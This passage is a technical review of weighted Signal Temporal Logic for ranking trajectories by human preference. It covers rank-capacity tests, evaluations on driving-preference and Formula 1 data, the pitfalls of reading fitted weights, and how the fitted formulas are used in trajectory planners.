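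"φ and φ" has just as many weights but can't produce any rankings beyond those φ can. Its score is the smallest of a·x, b·y, c·x and d·y. For lawful trajectories, this equals the smaller of min(a, c)·x and min(b, d)·y, which is the score φ gives with weights min(a, c) and min(b, d).

### Base weights and the sufficient condition

Trying every possible ranking is feasible for four trajectories, but for twelve it would require solving 479,001,600 separate fitting problems. Karagulle and colleagues instead use a single test based on base weights.

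A trajectory's score is the margin at the end of its critical path multiplied by its base weight, which is the product of all the weights along that path.

The test looks for one valuation at which all the trajectories tie in a particular way:

1. Every trajectory scores exactly 1.
2. Each has only one critical path, with no tie inside its min and max operations.
3. No two trajectories have the same predicate and time step at the end of their critical paths.
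4. The base weights are products of actual weights in the template.

"φ or φ" passes with a = 8, b = 1/2, c = 1/2 and d = 8. All four trajectories then score 1, and a different weight sets each score. Raising d by 2% raises the score of s₁ to 1.02 and leaves the others at 1, because the terms that contain d are not critical for them. Small separate changes to the four weights can therefore put the trajectories in any order. The same argument works in general because, at the tie, every entry that could change a critical path differs from 1 by some margin, so small enough changes to the weights leave all the critical paths unchanged.

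The third condition requires a separate predicate and time step for each trajectory, so φ alone, which has only two, cannot pass the test with four trajectories.

A MILP can look for such a valuation. It has two 0–1 variables for each trajectory and each subformula at each time step. When set to 1, one forces the subformula's value to be at most 1, and the other forces it to be at least 1. An "and" is at least 1 only if all its operands are, and at most 1 if at least one operand is. For "or", the two cases swap. The program requires both bounds for the whole formula, so every trajectory scores 1. A predicate with both bounds is critical, and the program allows it to be critical for only one trajectory. All other predicate values must differ from 1 by at least ε, and the solver maximizes ε. The template passes if the maximum is above zero. Pruning and logarithms keep the constraints linear.

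### When a pass is not a proof

Karagulle and colleagues present this condition as sufficient for rank-realizability. In their argument, they change each critical base weight independently, which is not always possible when base weights share a factor. An example is "always (x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0)" evaluated over two steps on four trajectories, each with one small margin.

| Trajectory | x at step 0 | y at step 0 | x at step 1 | y at step 1 |
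|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Q | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| R | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| S | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

When every weight is 1, all four trajectories score 1, each through its own critical path, so all four conditions hold. Near this point, the product of P's and S's scores equals the product of Q's and R's, because both products contain each of the four weights once. P and S therefore can't both outscore Q and R.

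Larger changes to the weights don't help. If P and S both score at least m, the base weights of x at step 0 and y at step 1 are at least m. Q and R can then both score less than m only if the other two base weights are below m, which the equal products rule out. The four of the 24 rankings that put P and S on top are therefore impossible, and by symmetry so are the four that put Q and R on top.

The engineer can check for this problem by writing each critical path as a row, with a 1 for every weight it passes through and a 0 for every other weight, and testing whether the rows are linearly independent. If they are, the weights can produce any combination of small changes to the critical base weights, and the proof holds. In the example, the rows are dependent because those for P and S have the same sum as those for Q and R. Splitting the formula into "always x ≥ 0, and always y ≥ 0" gives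 each margin its own step weight, which makes all 24 rankings achievable.

A failed test is inconclusive too. The template may be unable to produce some orders, or it may produce them all without satisfying the conditions on critical paths. Karagulle and colleagues leave open how to test efficiently for orders that a template cannot produce.

Comparing margins can prove that some rankings are impossible. Once every "not" has been moved inwards, if one trajectory's margins are at least as large as another's for every predicate at every time step, no weights can rank the first trajectory lower, and repeating the formula won't change that. The engineer can also sample weights and list the resulting rankings, all of which are achievable. The direct way to check a particular person's ranking is to run the exact fit.

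### Sets that contain violations

No choice of weights can rank a violating trajectory above a lawful one, so a template is never rank-realizable over a set that contains both. With p lawful and q violating trajectories, at most p! · q! rankings are possible. For ten lawful trajectories and two violating ones, that is at most 1/66 of the 12! possible orders.

A formula may not be able to produce even p! · q! rankings, because the same weights act on both groups. Suppose φ has to rank two lawful trajectories with margins (1, 2) and (2, 1), and two violations with margins (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). Each pair passes the test on its own, but both pairs change order at k = 1, so φ can produce only two of the four combinations. Karagulle and colleagues therefore require distinct critical paths across the whole set, not just within each group.

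### The robot navigation task

The main test case resembles the navigation task for which Mehdipour and colleagues chose weights by hand. A robot starts at (1, 1), visits region A or B, then moves to region C and stays there, avoiding the unsafe square U and keeping within the area E. As a formula, the task is

◇₍₀,₁₀₎(A ∨ B) ∧ ◇₍₁₀,₂₀₎□C ∧ □₍₀,₂₀₎¬U ∧ □₍₀,₂₀₎E,

where the subscripts give closed time intervals in seconds and each letter means "the robot is in this region".

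| Region | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 to 9 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 1 to 3 | 7 to 9 |
| C | 7 to 9 | 7 to 9 |
| U | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| E | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |

Karagulle and colleagues generated twelve lawful trajectories by drawing weight valuations at random and planning a route for each. The test failed on this set, as they had expected, because several routes differ very little in position over time, which makes them hard to put in every possible order.

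They then searched for the formula's rank-capacity by letting the solver choose the trajectories as well as the weights. They found a capacity of at least 45, the largest number for which the solver returned an answer within an hour. This lower bound depends on the same sufficient condition, so it needs the same check for shared weights.

The failure at twelve is consistent with the capacity of 45 because the capacity calculation allows trajectories that no robot could follow. In the version of this task in the 2025 paper by Karagulle and colleagues, the control input changes the robot's velocity, which then changes its position. A robot that starts at rest is therefore at (1, 1) at steps 0 and 1 on every route. Those two steps can't help distinguish routes, but the capacity calculation can give each trajectory different positions there. For a real system, the engineer should run the test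 on trajectories the system can produce, and treat the capacity only as a sign of how flexible the formula is.

### How repetition changes capacity

Karagulle and colleagues also computed lower bounds on capacity for several ways of repeating a formula. In the first table, φ is "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0" at a single time step.

| Formula | Number of predicates | Capacity at least |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 2 | 2 |
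| φ or φ | 4 | 2 |
| φ and φ | 4 | 4 |
| (φ or φ) and (φ or φ) | 8 | 4 |
| φ and φ and φ and φ | 8 | 8 |
| Two copies of "(φ or φ) and (φ or φ)", joined by "or" | 16 | 6 |

This φ is an "or", so the useful way to repeat it is now with "and", because joining copies with "or" only merges two maxes into one. The last formula has twice as many predicates as the one above it but a lower capacity, so the number of weights is a poor measure of what a formula can express.

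In the second table, φ is "always (x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0)" over the steps from 0 to T.

| Formula | T = 1 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| φ | 2 | 6 |
| φ or φ | 4 | 12 |
| φ and φ | 4 | 12 |
| (φ or φ) and (φ or φ) | 8 | 24 |
| φ or φ or φ or φ | 8 | 24 |

Here φ already contains both a min over time and a max over the alternatives. Either kind of repetition doubles the reported figure, and longer recordings also raise it.

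These figures are less reliable than those in the first table. The 2 for φ at T = 1 is too low, because three trajectories whose scores depend respectively on x at step 0, y at step 0 and x at step 1 can be ranked in all six orders. The 6 at T = 3 may be too high, because x and y share their step weights. Four step weights and two weights on the alternatives allow only five independent adjustments, too few to change six scores separately.

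### When to restructure the formula

Restructuring the template makes sense when people give steady, cycle-free answers that the exact solver proves it cannot match, especially if several people prefer the same unreachable order. The mildest change is to split a shared "always" so that each requirement has its own step weights. If that isn't enough, the engineer can repeat the part of the formula that causes the conflict, joining the copies with the operator that doesn't simply merge with that part. Neither change affects which trajectories satisfy the rule. But when one trajectory's margins are at least as large as another's everywhere, only a new or different clause can reverse their order, and that may change the rule.

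Extra capacity makes each answer less informative. In the four-trajectory example, a person who prefers s₁ to s₂ reveals the whole order under φ, because only values of k above 16 fit that answer. Under "φ or φ", the same answer gives no information about where s₃ and s₄ belong. A template that is rank-realizable over the 17 trajectories of a 2024 driving scene would allow about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ orders. If all of them were equally likely, identifying the right one would take more than 48 yes-or-no answers on average, compared with the 12 used for fitting in that study.

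A good fit is also weaker evidence that a more flexible template suits the person. φ can perfectly fit only a quarter of the possible orders of the four trajectories, while "φ or φ" can fit all of them. The engineer therefore has to test a more flexible template on answers that were not used to fit it.

The same trade-off appears in learning theory. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* bounds the error of ranking rules chosen to minimise mistakes on the training data, for families with a finite VC dimension V. The related analysis in *Discussion of "2004 IMS Medallion Lecture"* (2007) includes a term of order (V + log(1/δ))/n, where n is the amount of data and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails, so more flexible families need more data. Rank-capacity can't simply replace V in such a bound, so an engineer can't use it to calculate how many questions to ask.

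A small formula can overfit too. When Karagulle and colleagues removed the lap-time clause from their Formula 1 template and included cars that failed to start or finish, the fitted weights ordered 90.2% of the training pairs correctly but only 64.7% of the pairs in a later race. The full template scored 85.3% on both. They suggest penalizing the weights more strongly or using a formula that better represents the task. If a template leaves out something people care about, adding the missing clause is better than repeating existing ones.

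## How well fitted formulas predict preferences in driving and racing

A formula's high score on the comparisons used to fit it is weak evidence that it predicts preferences, because the search chose the weights to match those comparisons. Three published evaluations also test fitted formulas on comparisons left out of the fit. Two use people's comparisons of rides in an automated car, and the third uses finishing orders from Formula 1 races. Except for one overfitted racing formula, the fitted formulas ordered between 72% and 91% of the unseen pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Fitted formulas can therefore predict new comparisons, but it is much less clear that they do so better than simpler methods.

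### The driving pilot

For their 2023 study, Karagulle and colleagues recruited eight participants per scene, aged 25 to 35, three quarters of them men. Each participant chose the better ride in fifty pairs at the stop sign or the crossing. The researchers randomly split each person's answers into 35 for fitting and 15 for testing, and repeated this ten times.

Two standard methods serve as baselines for weighted STL. Both describe a ride by its frequency content in five bands and by its plain robustness. The Bradley–Terry baseline scores a ride with a weighted sum of these features. The support vector machine (SVM), a general-purpose classifier, uses the difference between two rides' features to predict which ride the person prefers. The table gives the average accuracy over all participants and splits.

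| Method | Stop sign, training | Stop sign, test | Crossing, training | Crossing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random sampling | 81.2% | 77.0% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Weighted STL, gradient descent | 80.2% | 72.4% | – | – |
| Bradley–Terry | 82.7% | 75.7% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| SVM | 78.9% | 76.7% | 88.3% | 88.7% |

Gradient descent has no results for the crossing because it converged too slowly there. For the stop sign, the table reports its best pair of training and test accuracies from eleven starting points. If test accuracy influenced that choice, the reported 72.4% overstates how well the method predicts new preferences, but it is still the lowest test accuracy in the table.

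The differences between the other methods are small given the amount of data. With 15 test pairs, a single answer changes the accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. Averaging over the ten splits helps less than it seems, because they reuse the same 400 answers per scene. At the stop sign, random sampling leads the SVM by 0.3 points and Bradley–Terry by 1.3 points, or about one and five answers out of 400, so the three are effectively tied. At the crossing, random sampling leads the SVM by 2.7 points, or about eleven answers. If the two methods disagree on a tenth of all answers, the standard error of this lead is about 1.6 points, ignoring differences between the eight people. Weighted STL may well be better there, but a larger study could easily reverse the order.

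The training figures are even weaker evidence. Suppose a participant answered all 35 training questions by tossing a coin. If the 1,000 sampled valuations made independent predictions, the best of them would still match about 27 answers, or 77%. Real valuations often make the same predictions, so their best match would be lower, but a training accuracy of 81.2% is still less impressive than it looks. Test accuracy doesn't have this problem, because the chosen valuation would be expected to match only half of a coin-tosser's held-out answers, however many valuations the search tried.

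The averages omit plain STL, the most relevant comparison. Karagulle and colleagues scored it on every split and concluded that random sampling improves on it, but they show those results only in plots for four participants. Without its average, readers cannot tell how much of the 91.4% at the crossing comes from the fitted weights rather than the rule itself. Every method that ran on both scenes did 12 to 14 points better at the crossing, so the crossing questions were probably easier. Participants repeated only the stop-sign questions, so their consistency at the crossing is unknown.

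### Lawful rides against unlawful ones

Karagulle and colleagues also simulated unlawful approaches to the stop sign, paired them with lawful ones, and counted how often each model ranked the lawful ride higher. They trained each method first on one participant's fifty pairs of lawful rides, and then on those pairs plus fifty mixed ones.

| Method | Trained on lawful pairs only | Trained on lawful and mixed pairs |
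|---|---|---|
| Weighted STL, random sampling | 100% | 100% |
| Bradley–Terry | 40% | 87% |
| SVM | 31% | 100% |

The test sets contained 100 mixed pairs for the first column and 50 for the second.

The 100% for weighted STL follows from soundness and would be the same for any participant and any weights, so it confirms only that the software computes the score correctly. The rise in training accuracy from 92% to the 96% that Karagulle and colleagues report also follows from arithmetic. The formula matched 46 of the 50 lawful pairs (92%), and adding 50 mixed pairs, which it is certain to match, brings the total to 96 out of 100.

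The baselines did worse than chance when trained only on lawful rides, possibly because they extrapolated badly. If a participant prefers the quicker of two full stops, a model that doesn't encode the rule may score a car that never stops even higher. Adding pairs of one lawful and one unlawful ride to the training data largely fixed this, and the SVM then made no mistakes. But a model that errs on 5% of such pairs would still get all fifty right in a fifty-pair test about 8% of the time. Karagulle and colleagues add that violations usually have to come from a simulator, which may not be realistic.

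However, the SVM would get the same guarantee if it ranked only the rides that pass an unweighted STL check. The experiment therefore supports using a rule check, but not weighted STL in particular.

### The driving simulator

In their 2024 study, Karagulle and colleagues seated eleven people in a driving simulator with a 250-degree projection and replayed the professional drivers' rides to them. They discarded one participant's overtaking data, which left 21 cases, each pairing one person with one scene. In each case, the participant answered an adaptive questionnaire of at most twelve questions, and the fitted formula then ranked the scene's 17 rides. Participants answered three more questions to check this ranking, comparing the top-ranked ride with the lowest-ranked, the median and a random ride.

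The fitted formulas matched 94% of the training answers and 79% of the validation answers. In the 17 cases where the questionnaire reached its 99% confidence level, the formulas matched 86% of the validation answers.

| Validation answers matched | Confident cases | Other cases | Expected if all 21 formulas guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 11 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 2 of 3 | 5 | 0 | 7.9 |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 7.9 |
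| 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |

Across the whole group, the formulas matched 50 of 63 answers, which is clearly better than guessing. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 68% to 88% if the answers are independent. In the four cases without high confidence, the formulas matched 6 of 12 answers, no better than guessing. The confidence level may therefore help an engineer decide when to ask more questions, though four cases are too few to be sure.

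Three questions show very little about how well a formula predicts a single participant's preferences. A formula that predicts at chance will match all three answers one time in eight, and one that is right 79% of the time will match all three only about half the time. A perfect result therefore doesn't show that a participant's formula is accurate, and one wrong prediction isn't enough to reject it.

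All three questions also involve the top-ranked ride, so they test whether the person likes that ride, but not whether the formula orders the other 16 correctly. The comparison with the lowest-ranked ride is probably easy as well. This part of the study had no baseline, so the 79% may partly reflect rides that nearly everyone likes, which would win most comparisons whichever participant's formula ranked them first.

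The fitted formulas differed between people. One participant's formula ranked two similar crossing rides second and eleventh, while another's ranked them thirteenth and fifth. But twelve answers leave most of the weights undetermined, so two people with identical preferences could also get different formulas.

The 94% agreement in training is again easy to reach by chance. The best of 1,000 independent sets of coin tosses would match at least 11 of 12 answers about 96% of the time. Karagulle and colleagues also expected people who often asked to see a ride again to be less certain and harder to predict, but the data were inconclusive. Participant 7 asked for no replays in the crossing scene and Participant 11 asked for five, yet the formulas matched every answer from both.

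A more basic weakness is that participants could not feel the rides. The simulator's motion base was on while the professional drivers recorded the rides, but off while the participants watched them. Acceleration and jerk are two of the four requirements in the crossing template, and participants had to judge both by eye. Passengers in a moving car might rank the same rides differently.

### Formula 1 at Monza

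In their 2025 study, Karagulle and colleagues used race results instead of people's answers. They fitted a template to the finishing orders of the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza and tested it on the 2025 race. They left out 2023 because a false start shortened that race from 53 laps to 51.

The full template has five clauses, for laps completed, grid position, the gap to the car in front, lap times and pit stops. The reduced template omits the lap-time clause. Karagulle and colleagues corrected each lap time for pit stops and for fuel weight, at 0.033 seconds per kilogram, so a full 100 kg load adds 3.3 seconds. They ran the experiment once with finishers only and once with all cars, including those that retired or never started. Accuracy is the share of driver pairs that the formula puts in the right order.

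| Template and method | Finishers only, training | Finishers only, test | All cars, training | All cars, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, random sampling | 86.7 ± 0.6% | 82.5 ± 2.6% | 81.2 ± 0.8% | 78.8 ± 10.4% |
| Full, MILP | 92.9% | 81.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Reduced, random sampling | 86.7 ± 0.7% | 82.5 ± 2.5% | 81.3 ± 0.8% | 78.9 ± 10.0% |
| Reduced, MILP | 93.9% | 81.7% | 90.2% | 64.7% |

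The figures for random sampling are means and standard deviations over repeated searches, and those for the MILP come from single, time-limited runs.

The MILP beat sampling by 4 to 9 points in every comparison on the training races. On the test race, it lost this advantage among the 18 finishers, ordering 125 of 153 pairs correctly (81.7%), one fewer than the average random search. With all cars included, the MILP beat the sampling average by 6.5 points using the full template, but individual searches varied by 10 points, so this could be luck. With the reduced template, it did much worse, ordering 123 of 190 pairs correctly, against about 150 for the average search. Better optimisation of the weights therefore didn't reliably improve predictions.

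The cause is probably that three races leave many valuations that fit almost equally well but give different predictions about which drivers come out ahead in a fourth. The standard deviations for all cars support this, since different random searches agreed to within about a point on the training races but differed by around 10 points on the test race. Collisions and technical failures make the problem worse, because weights that explain one year's retirements may not explain the next year's.

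The MILP results also suggest that the solver stopped well short of the best weights. If every car satisfies the lap-time clause, the full template can copy any ranking of the reduced one by giving that clause a weight so large, relative to the others, that it never sets the score. The full template's best possible training accuracy is then at least as high as the reduced template's. Yet the solver reached 85.3% with the full template and 90.2% with the reduced one. Either it ran out of time on the larger problem, or the penalty on the weights pulled it away from the better solution, or some cars violated the lap-time clause.

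This experiment has only one test race, so it can't show how much accuracy varies from race to race. The 190 pairs are far from independent, since one leading car that breaks down can reverse up to 19 of them. The drivers, cars and teams had partly changed since the training races, which makes the test harder, but the track was the same.

Simple baselines are missing here too. One is the sum of each finisher's uncorrected lap times. Since the finishing order is essentially the order of total race times, this sum would recover nearly all of it, apart from time penalties and lapped cars. Weighted STL can't add up lap times because its min picks out a single lap. Another baseline is the starting grid, which is known before the race begins.

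Karagulle and colleagues also ran a test closer to forecasting, using the formula to score only the laps completed so far. Among finishers in the 2025 race, accuracy exceeded 85% after fifteen laps, slightly above the 81.7% for the complete race, so the later laps didn't improve the prediction. They describe the whole experiment as a proof of concept for ranking with temporal logic, not a source of insight into Formula 1.

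### Related studies and replications

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) is a much larger study of driving preferences that used rules but not weighted STL. The researchers collected 40,560 judgments from 65 people on 1,682 pairs of simulated rides in 92 traffic scenarios. They scored each ride by how badly it violated 14 rules, such as keeping clear of pedestrians and staying in lane, then compared several ways of combining those scores to predict the crowd's consensus rather than one person's preferences.

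| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Priority order of the rules, written by experts without the data | 78.9% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of violations) | 79.1% |
| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 82.3% |
| The median annotator | 84.1% |

The first figure excludes 118 pairs that the experts' hand-written priority order could not compare. This order was about as accurate as a fitted weighted sum, and it was safer. In one scenario, logistic regression and the random forest both preferred hitting a pedestrian to hitting a vehicle, although 29 of 34 annotators chose the opposite. But a strict order can be too rigid. All 14 annotators who saw another pair preferred a brief, slight drift onto the wrong side of the road to passing very close to another vehicle, while the experts' order ranked the two rides the other way round.

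Helou and colleagues also show that accuracy depends strongly on which pairs annotators compare. The random forest got 93% of pairs right when the annotators were nearly unanimous, but only 61% when they were almost evenly split. This makes accuracies from different studies hard to compare, especially since the 2023 pilot left out rides that looked too similar.

*Encoding Human Driving Styles in Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Karlsson, van Waveren and colleagues, 2021) used STL to generate aggressive, neutral and defensive rides. Participants in an online study perceived these as distinct styles. Most tended to prefer a more defensive style, and their preference correlated with how they described their own driving. If most passengers prefer the same style, a single formula for everyone might predict almost as well as a personal one. Neither of the two weighted STL studies with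 human participants tested this.

As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated any of the three evaluations. The most recent work on the method comes from the original group and involves no new participants. In it, Karagulle and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies assumed weighted STL could express people's preferences and checked this only by experiment. Other groups could start without recruiting participants, because the pilot's code and data, the racing data, and the annotations from *The Reasonable Crowd* are all public.

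### Testing a new fit

Before fitting a formula to new answers, an engineer should set some pairs aside for testing. Random pairs are best, because pairs chosen by an adaptive questionnaire, or pairs that all include the top-ranked ride, don't represent the whole ranking. The table shows how precisely different numbers of held-out answers estimate accuracy when the true value is 80%.

| Held-out answers | Where this number occurs | Standard error |
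|---|---|---|
| 3 | One simulator case | 23 points |
| 15 | One split in the pilot | 10 points |
| 63 | All simulator cases together | 5 points |
| 400 | One scene in the pilot, all participants | 2 points |

Few people will answer 400 questions, so an engineer can usually show that the method works for a group, but not that it works for a particular passenger.

The engineer should also test simpler models on the same held-out answers. Comparing the fitted formula with plain STL shows what the weights add to the rule. Comparing it with a rule check followed by a weighted sum of the clauses' margins shows whether the min and max improve on ordinary regression. Comparing it with a formula fitted to other people's answers shows whether personalisation helps. Each comparison should count only the pairs that exactly one of the two models gets right. Suppose that, in 15 pairs, the fitted formula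 alone is right five times and plain STL alone is right once. Two equally good models would produce a result at least this favourable to the fitted formula 11% of the time, so the engineer needs more answers before concluding that either model is better.

Asking a person the same question more than once shows how consistent their answers are, which limits how accurately a formula can predict them. If someone picks their usual option 90% of the time, a formula that predicts 88% of their answers has almost no room for improvement. The same accuracy would be mediocre for someone who always gives the same answer to a repeated question.

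Held-out pairs are an easier test if their rides also appear in the training pairs. If an engineer reserves four of 17 rides, 78 pairs remain for fitting, 52 combine a familiar ride with a new one, and six contain only new rides. A controller will produce rides that nobody has compared, so accuracy on new rides matters most. Helou and colleagues went further and kept whole traffic scenarios out of the training data. An engineer could run a similar test on the Monza data by holding out each of the four races in turn.

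Repeating the fit from several random starting points is also worthwhile. The resulting formulas may match the training answers equally well but disagree on held-out pairs, as they did for the Monza races with all cars. In that case, the data do not determine the weights, and the engineer should collect more answers or hold some of the weights fixed before relying on any one formula.

Safety needs a different test, because soundness already guarantees that rides satisfying the formula score higher than rides violating it. The engineer should ask someone who knows the traffic rules to label a varied set of rides, including near misses, and check that every lawful ride has a positive score and every unlawful one a negative score. A wrong sign would reveal a mistake in the template, such as a missing speed limit or a reversed inequality.

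## Reading the fitted weights and using the formula in a controller

An engineer may want to read the fitted weights to learn what the passenger cares about, or use them to plan new rides. Under the multiplicative rule, the size of a weight is hard to interpret and only the order of the resulting scores has a clear meaning, as Karagulle and colleagues wrote in 2024. In 2025, Karagulle and colleagues used the same rule but wrote that each learned weight directly measures the relative importance of its subformula or time step. That claim is incorrect for this rule.

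### Why the smaller weight can mark the more important rule

Suppose the two conjuncts of the running example are a speed limit of 5 m/s and a minimum distance of 2 m, and the passenger ranks the rides A, B, C. The formula gives that order only if the distance weight is more than twice the speed weight, for example 1 for distance and 1/3 for speed.

| Ride | Speed margin | Distance margin | Speed margin × 1/3 | Distance margin × 1 | Conjunct that sets the score |
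|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 1 | distance |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | speed |
| C | 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 5 | speed |

The passenger's ranking matches the order of the speed margins exactly and reverses the order of the distance margins, so this passenger seems to care about driving slowly. Speed nevertheless has the smaller weight. The score is the minimum of the products of weight and margin, so when both conjuncts are satisfied, the one with the smaller weight is more likely to set the score. Reading these weights as "distance matters three times as much as speed" therefore gets the preference backwards.

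The direction depends on the operator and on whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. The table shows which weight sets the score when the operands have equal margins.

| Operator | All operands satisfied | All operands violated |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "always" | the smaller weight | the larger weight |
| "Or", "eventually" | the larger weight | the smaller weight |

### The reversal for violations

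With the weights in the first row of that table, 1/3 and 1, a ride that breaks only the speed limit, by 1 m/s, scores −1/3, while a ride that breaks only the distance rule, by 1 m, scores −1. The formula therefore penalizes speeding less, even though speed was what mattered to this passenger among rides that broke neither rule.

The reversal is dangerous for a passenger with the opposite taste, who ranks the rides C, B, A, with the widest distance first. Weights of 1 on speed and 0.25 on distance produce this order. With these weights, speeding by 1 m/s scores −1, and passing the pedestrian 1 m too close scores −0.25. If a blocked road forced a choice between the two, a controller that maximised this score would pass too close, even though this passenger prefers the ride that keeps farthest from the pedestrian.

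The normalised rule that Mehdipour and colleagues defined in 2020 avoids the reversal because it multiplies the robustness of a satisfied conjunct by one minus its weight, and the robustness of a violated conjunct by its weight. Both rows below give the lawful ranking A, B, C.

| Rule | Speed weight | Distance weight | 1 m/s too fast | 1 m too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | 1/3 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
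| 2020 rule | 3/4 | 1/4 | −3/4 | −1/4 |

Under the 2020 rule, speed has the larger weight, and breaking the speed limit is the worse violation. This is consistent but not necessarily safe. A controller using the rule would now pass the pedestrian too closely when driving the first passenger, who merely likes slow rides.

The participants in the driving studies only compared lawful rides, so there is no evidence for either rule here. It seems better for the engineer to decide separately which violations are worse. Mehdipour and colleagues did this by hand for their blocked road. Another option is a lexicographic order, which compares trajectories on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this idea to motion planning.

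### Better ways to read a fit

An engineer who wants to know what drives a fitted ranking can look at the scores instead of the weights.

To find the critical conjuncts, a reader can identify the conjunct and time step that set each ride's score, then count how often each conjunct appears. In the example, speed sets two of the three scores. The count alone can mislead, because a conjunct with the same margin in every ride could set every score without separating any two rides.

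**Deletion.** Remove one conjunct, keep the other weights, and count the pairs that change order. Without the distance rule, the example still gives A, B, C. Without the speed limit, it gives C, B, A, and all three pairs are wrong. So the conjunct with three times the weight contributes nothing to this ranking. (The deletion is only for analysis, of course. The distance rule stays in the formula.)

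Changing one weight until a pair flips shows how tightly the answers constrain it. With the speed weight fixed at 1/3, the distance weight can fall from 1 to 2/3 before A and B tie, and it can rise without limit. The answers therefore establish only that the ratio of the distance weight to the speed weight is above 2, and the search happened to return 3.

A pair can keep its order even when the critical conjunct changes. Karagulle and colleagues' 2026 proof uses the gap between the critical value and its nearest competitors, which shows how far a weight can move before the critical conjunct changes. The distance weight can rise by a third before speed replaces distance as ride A's critical conjunct, while the speed weight can rise fifteenfold before distance replaces speed as ride C's.

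Varying one weight at a time understates the uncertainty when several weights can change together. To account for joint changes, the engineer can add the matched answers to the integer program as fixed constraints and solve for the smallest and largest possible difference between the logarithms of two weights. If that range includes zero, the answers do not determine which weight is larger.

In a nested formula, a factor can move from one level to another without changing any score, so the engineer should compare base weights rather than individual weights. The weights also depend on the units of the signals.

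### The order of importance reported for Formula 1

After fitting the Monza races, Karagulle and colleagues listed the five clauses of their template by importance.

| Place | Finishers only | All cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grid position | Lap times |
| 2 | Lap times | Completed laps |
| 3 | Pit stops | Grid position |
| 4 | Gap to the car in front | Pit stops |
| 5 | Completed laps | Gap to the car in front |

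They say that the order comes from the learned weights, but they publish neither the weights nor the sorting method. The method matters because an "and" joins the five clauses. If they put the largest weight first, the top clause is, other things being equal, the least likely to set a satisfying car's score. If they put the smallest first, the list is closer to how a reader would interpret it. Most of the clauses also contain an "always" with a weight for each lap, so no single number represents one of those clauses.

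Part of the change between the two columns probably comes from the data. Finishers complete nearly the same number of laps, so the clause on laps completed can hardly separate them. A car that retires early has a much smaller margin on that clause.

Karagulle and colleagues also fitted a template without the lap-time clause, which allows a rough check of the list. That clause is second on the list for finishers, yet accuracy on the 2025 race was the same without it. This is weak evidence against the list, because refitting can change the other clauses' weights to make up for the missing one. It would be more informative to delete each clause without refitting and report the critical clause for each driver, then repeat both checks for several fits that match the training races about equally well. Karagulle and colleagues suggest that the order could help teams with race-day strategy, but it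 can't support that use without these checks.

### Planning a trajectory from the formula

Fitting searches for weights using the known margins of the trajectories. Planning instead keeps the weights fixed and searches for control inputs, such as acceleration and steering, which determine the trajectory and therefore its margins.

Mehdipour and colleagues state the problem as follows. Choose the inputs that maximise

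r(s, w) − λ · J,

where J is a cost on the inputs and λ sets its influence. The trajectory must follow the vehicle's equations of motion, and its score r must exceed a chosen lower bound ε of zero or more. In their demonstration with regions A and B, the vehicle moved for 20 steps, J was half the sum of the squared inputs, and λ was 0.05. They used a smooth version of the 2020 rule so that an optimiser could follow its gradient. Planning took about 1.2 seconds on a 2.5 GHz Mac, and the weights added nothing to the computing time.

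Cardona, Kamale and Vasile (2025), in *STL and wSTL control synthesis*, plan with mixed-integer linear programming instead. Planning with this technique is easier than fitting with it because, when the weights are known constants and the predicates are linear, each weighted margin is linear in the trajectory and the program needs no logarithms. The vehicle model must also be linear, or the engineer must approximate it with a linear one.

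The lower bound on r keeps the plan lawful. When the objective includes a cost, the planner could otherwise choose an unlawful trajectory with a lower cost over a lawful one. If the planner maximised r alone, it wouldn't need the bound whenever some achievable trajectory had a positive score, because the best trajectory would also have a positive score. If no lawful trajectory exists, the bounded problem has no solution, and the controller needs a fallback plan with its own ranking of violations.

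The guarantee also covers only the time steps in the plan. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026) point out in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* that a trajectory can obey an "always" rule at every sampled time and break it in between. In the robot navigation task, the unsafe square runs from 3 to 6 on both axes. A robot that moved from (2.9, 4.5) to (6.1, 4.5) in one step would pass the check at both ends but drive straight through the square. Uzun and Açıkmeşe enforce the rule in continuous time by adding extra states to the equations of motion. A simpler remedy is to use shorter time steps and a wider safety margin.

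### One rule for the fit and the planner

The planner has to use the same weighted rule as the fit, because the two rules can rank lawful rides in opposite orders. The table shows the 2020 rule applied with the weights that gave the order A, B, C under the multiplicative rule. The 2020 rule normalises these weights to 1/4 and 3/4.

| Ride | Multiplicative rule | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 |
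| B | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The planner would aim for rides like C, which the passenger likes least. Nothing would look wrong, because the planned ride would be lawful and the software would report a high score.

For a single "and" over n satisfied conjuncts, the engineer can convert the weights. The normalised weight that reproduces the multiplicative ranking is

w̄ᵢ = 1 − (n − 1) · wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

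With two conjuncts, this swaps the normalised weights, but with more, a normalised weight can come out negative. For weights of 4, 1 and 1, the first would be −1/3, so the 2020 rule has no equivalent weights. Using the same rule throughout is safer.

Smooth scores can also rank rides differently from the exact score, though the problem is milder. A planner that uses a smooth score, such as the generalised mean of Uzun and Açıkmeşe, could generate several candidate trajectories and then choose among them with the exact weighted score. Before planning, the engineer should also score the recorded rides with the planner's code and confirm that the ranking matches the one from the fit.

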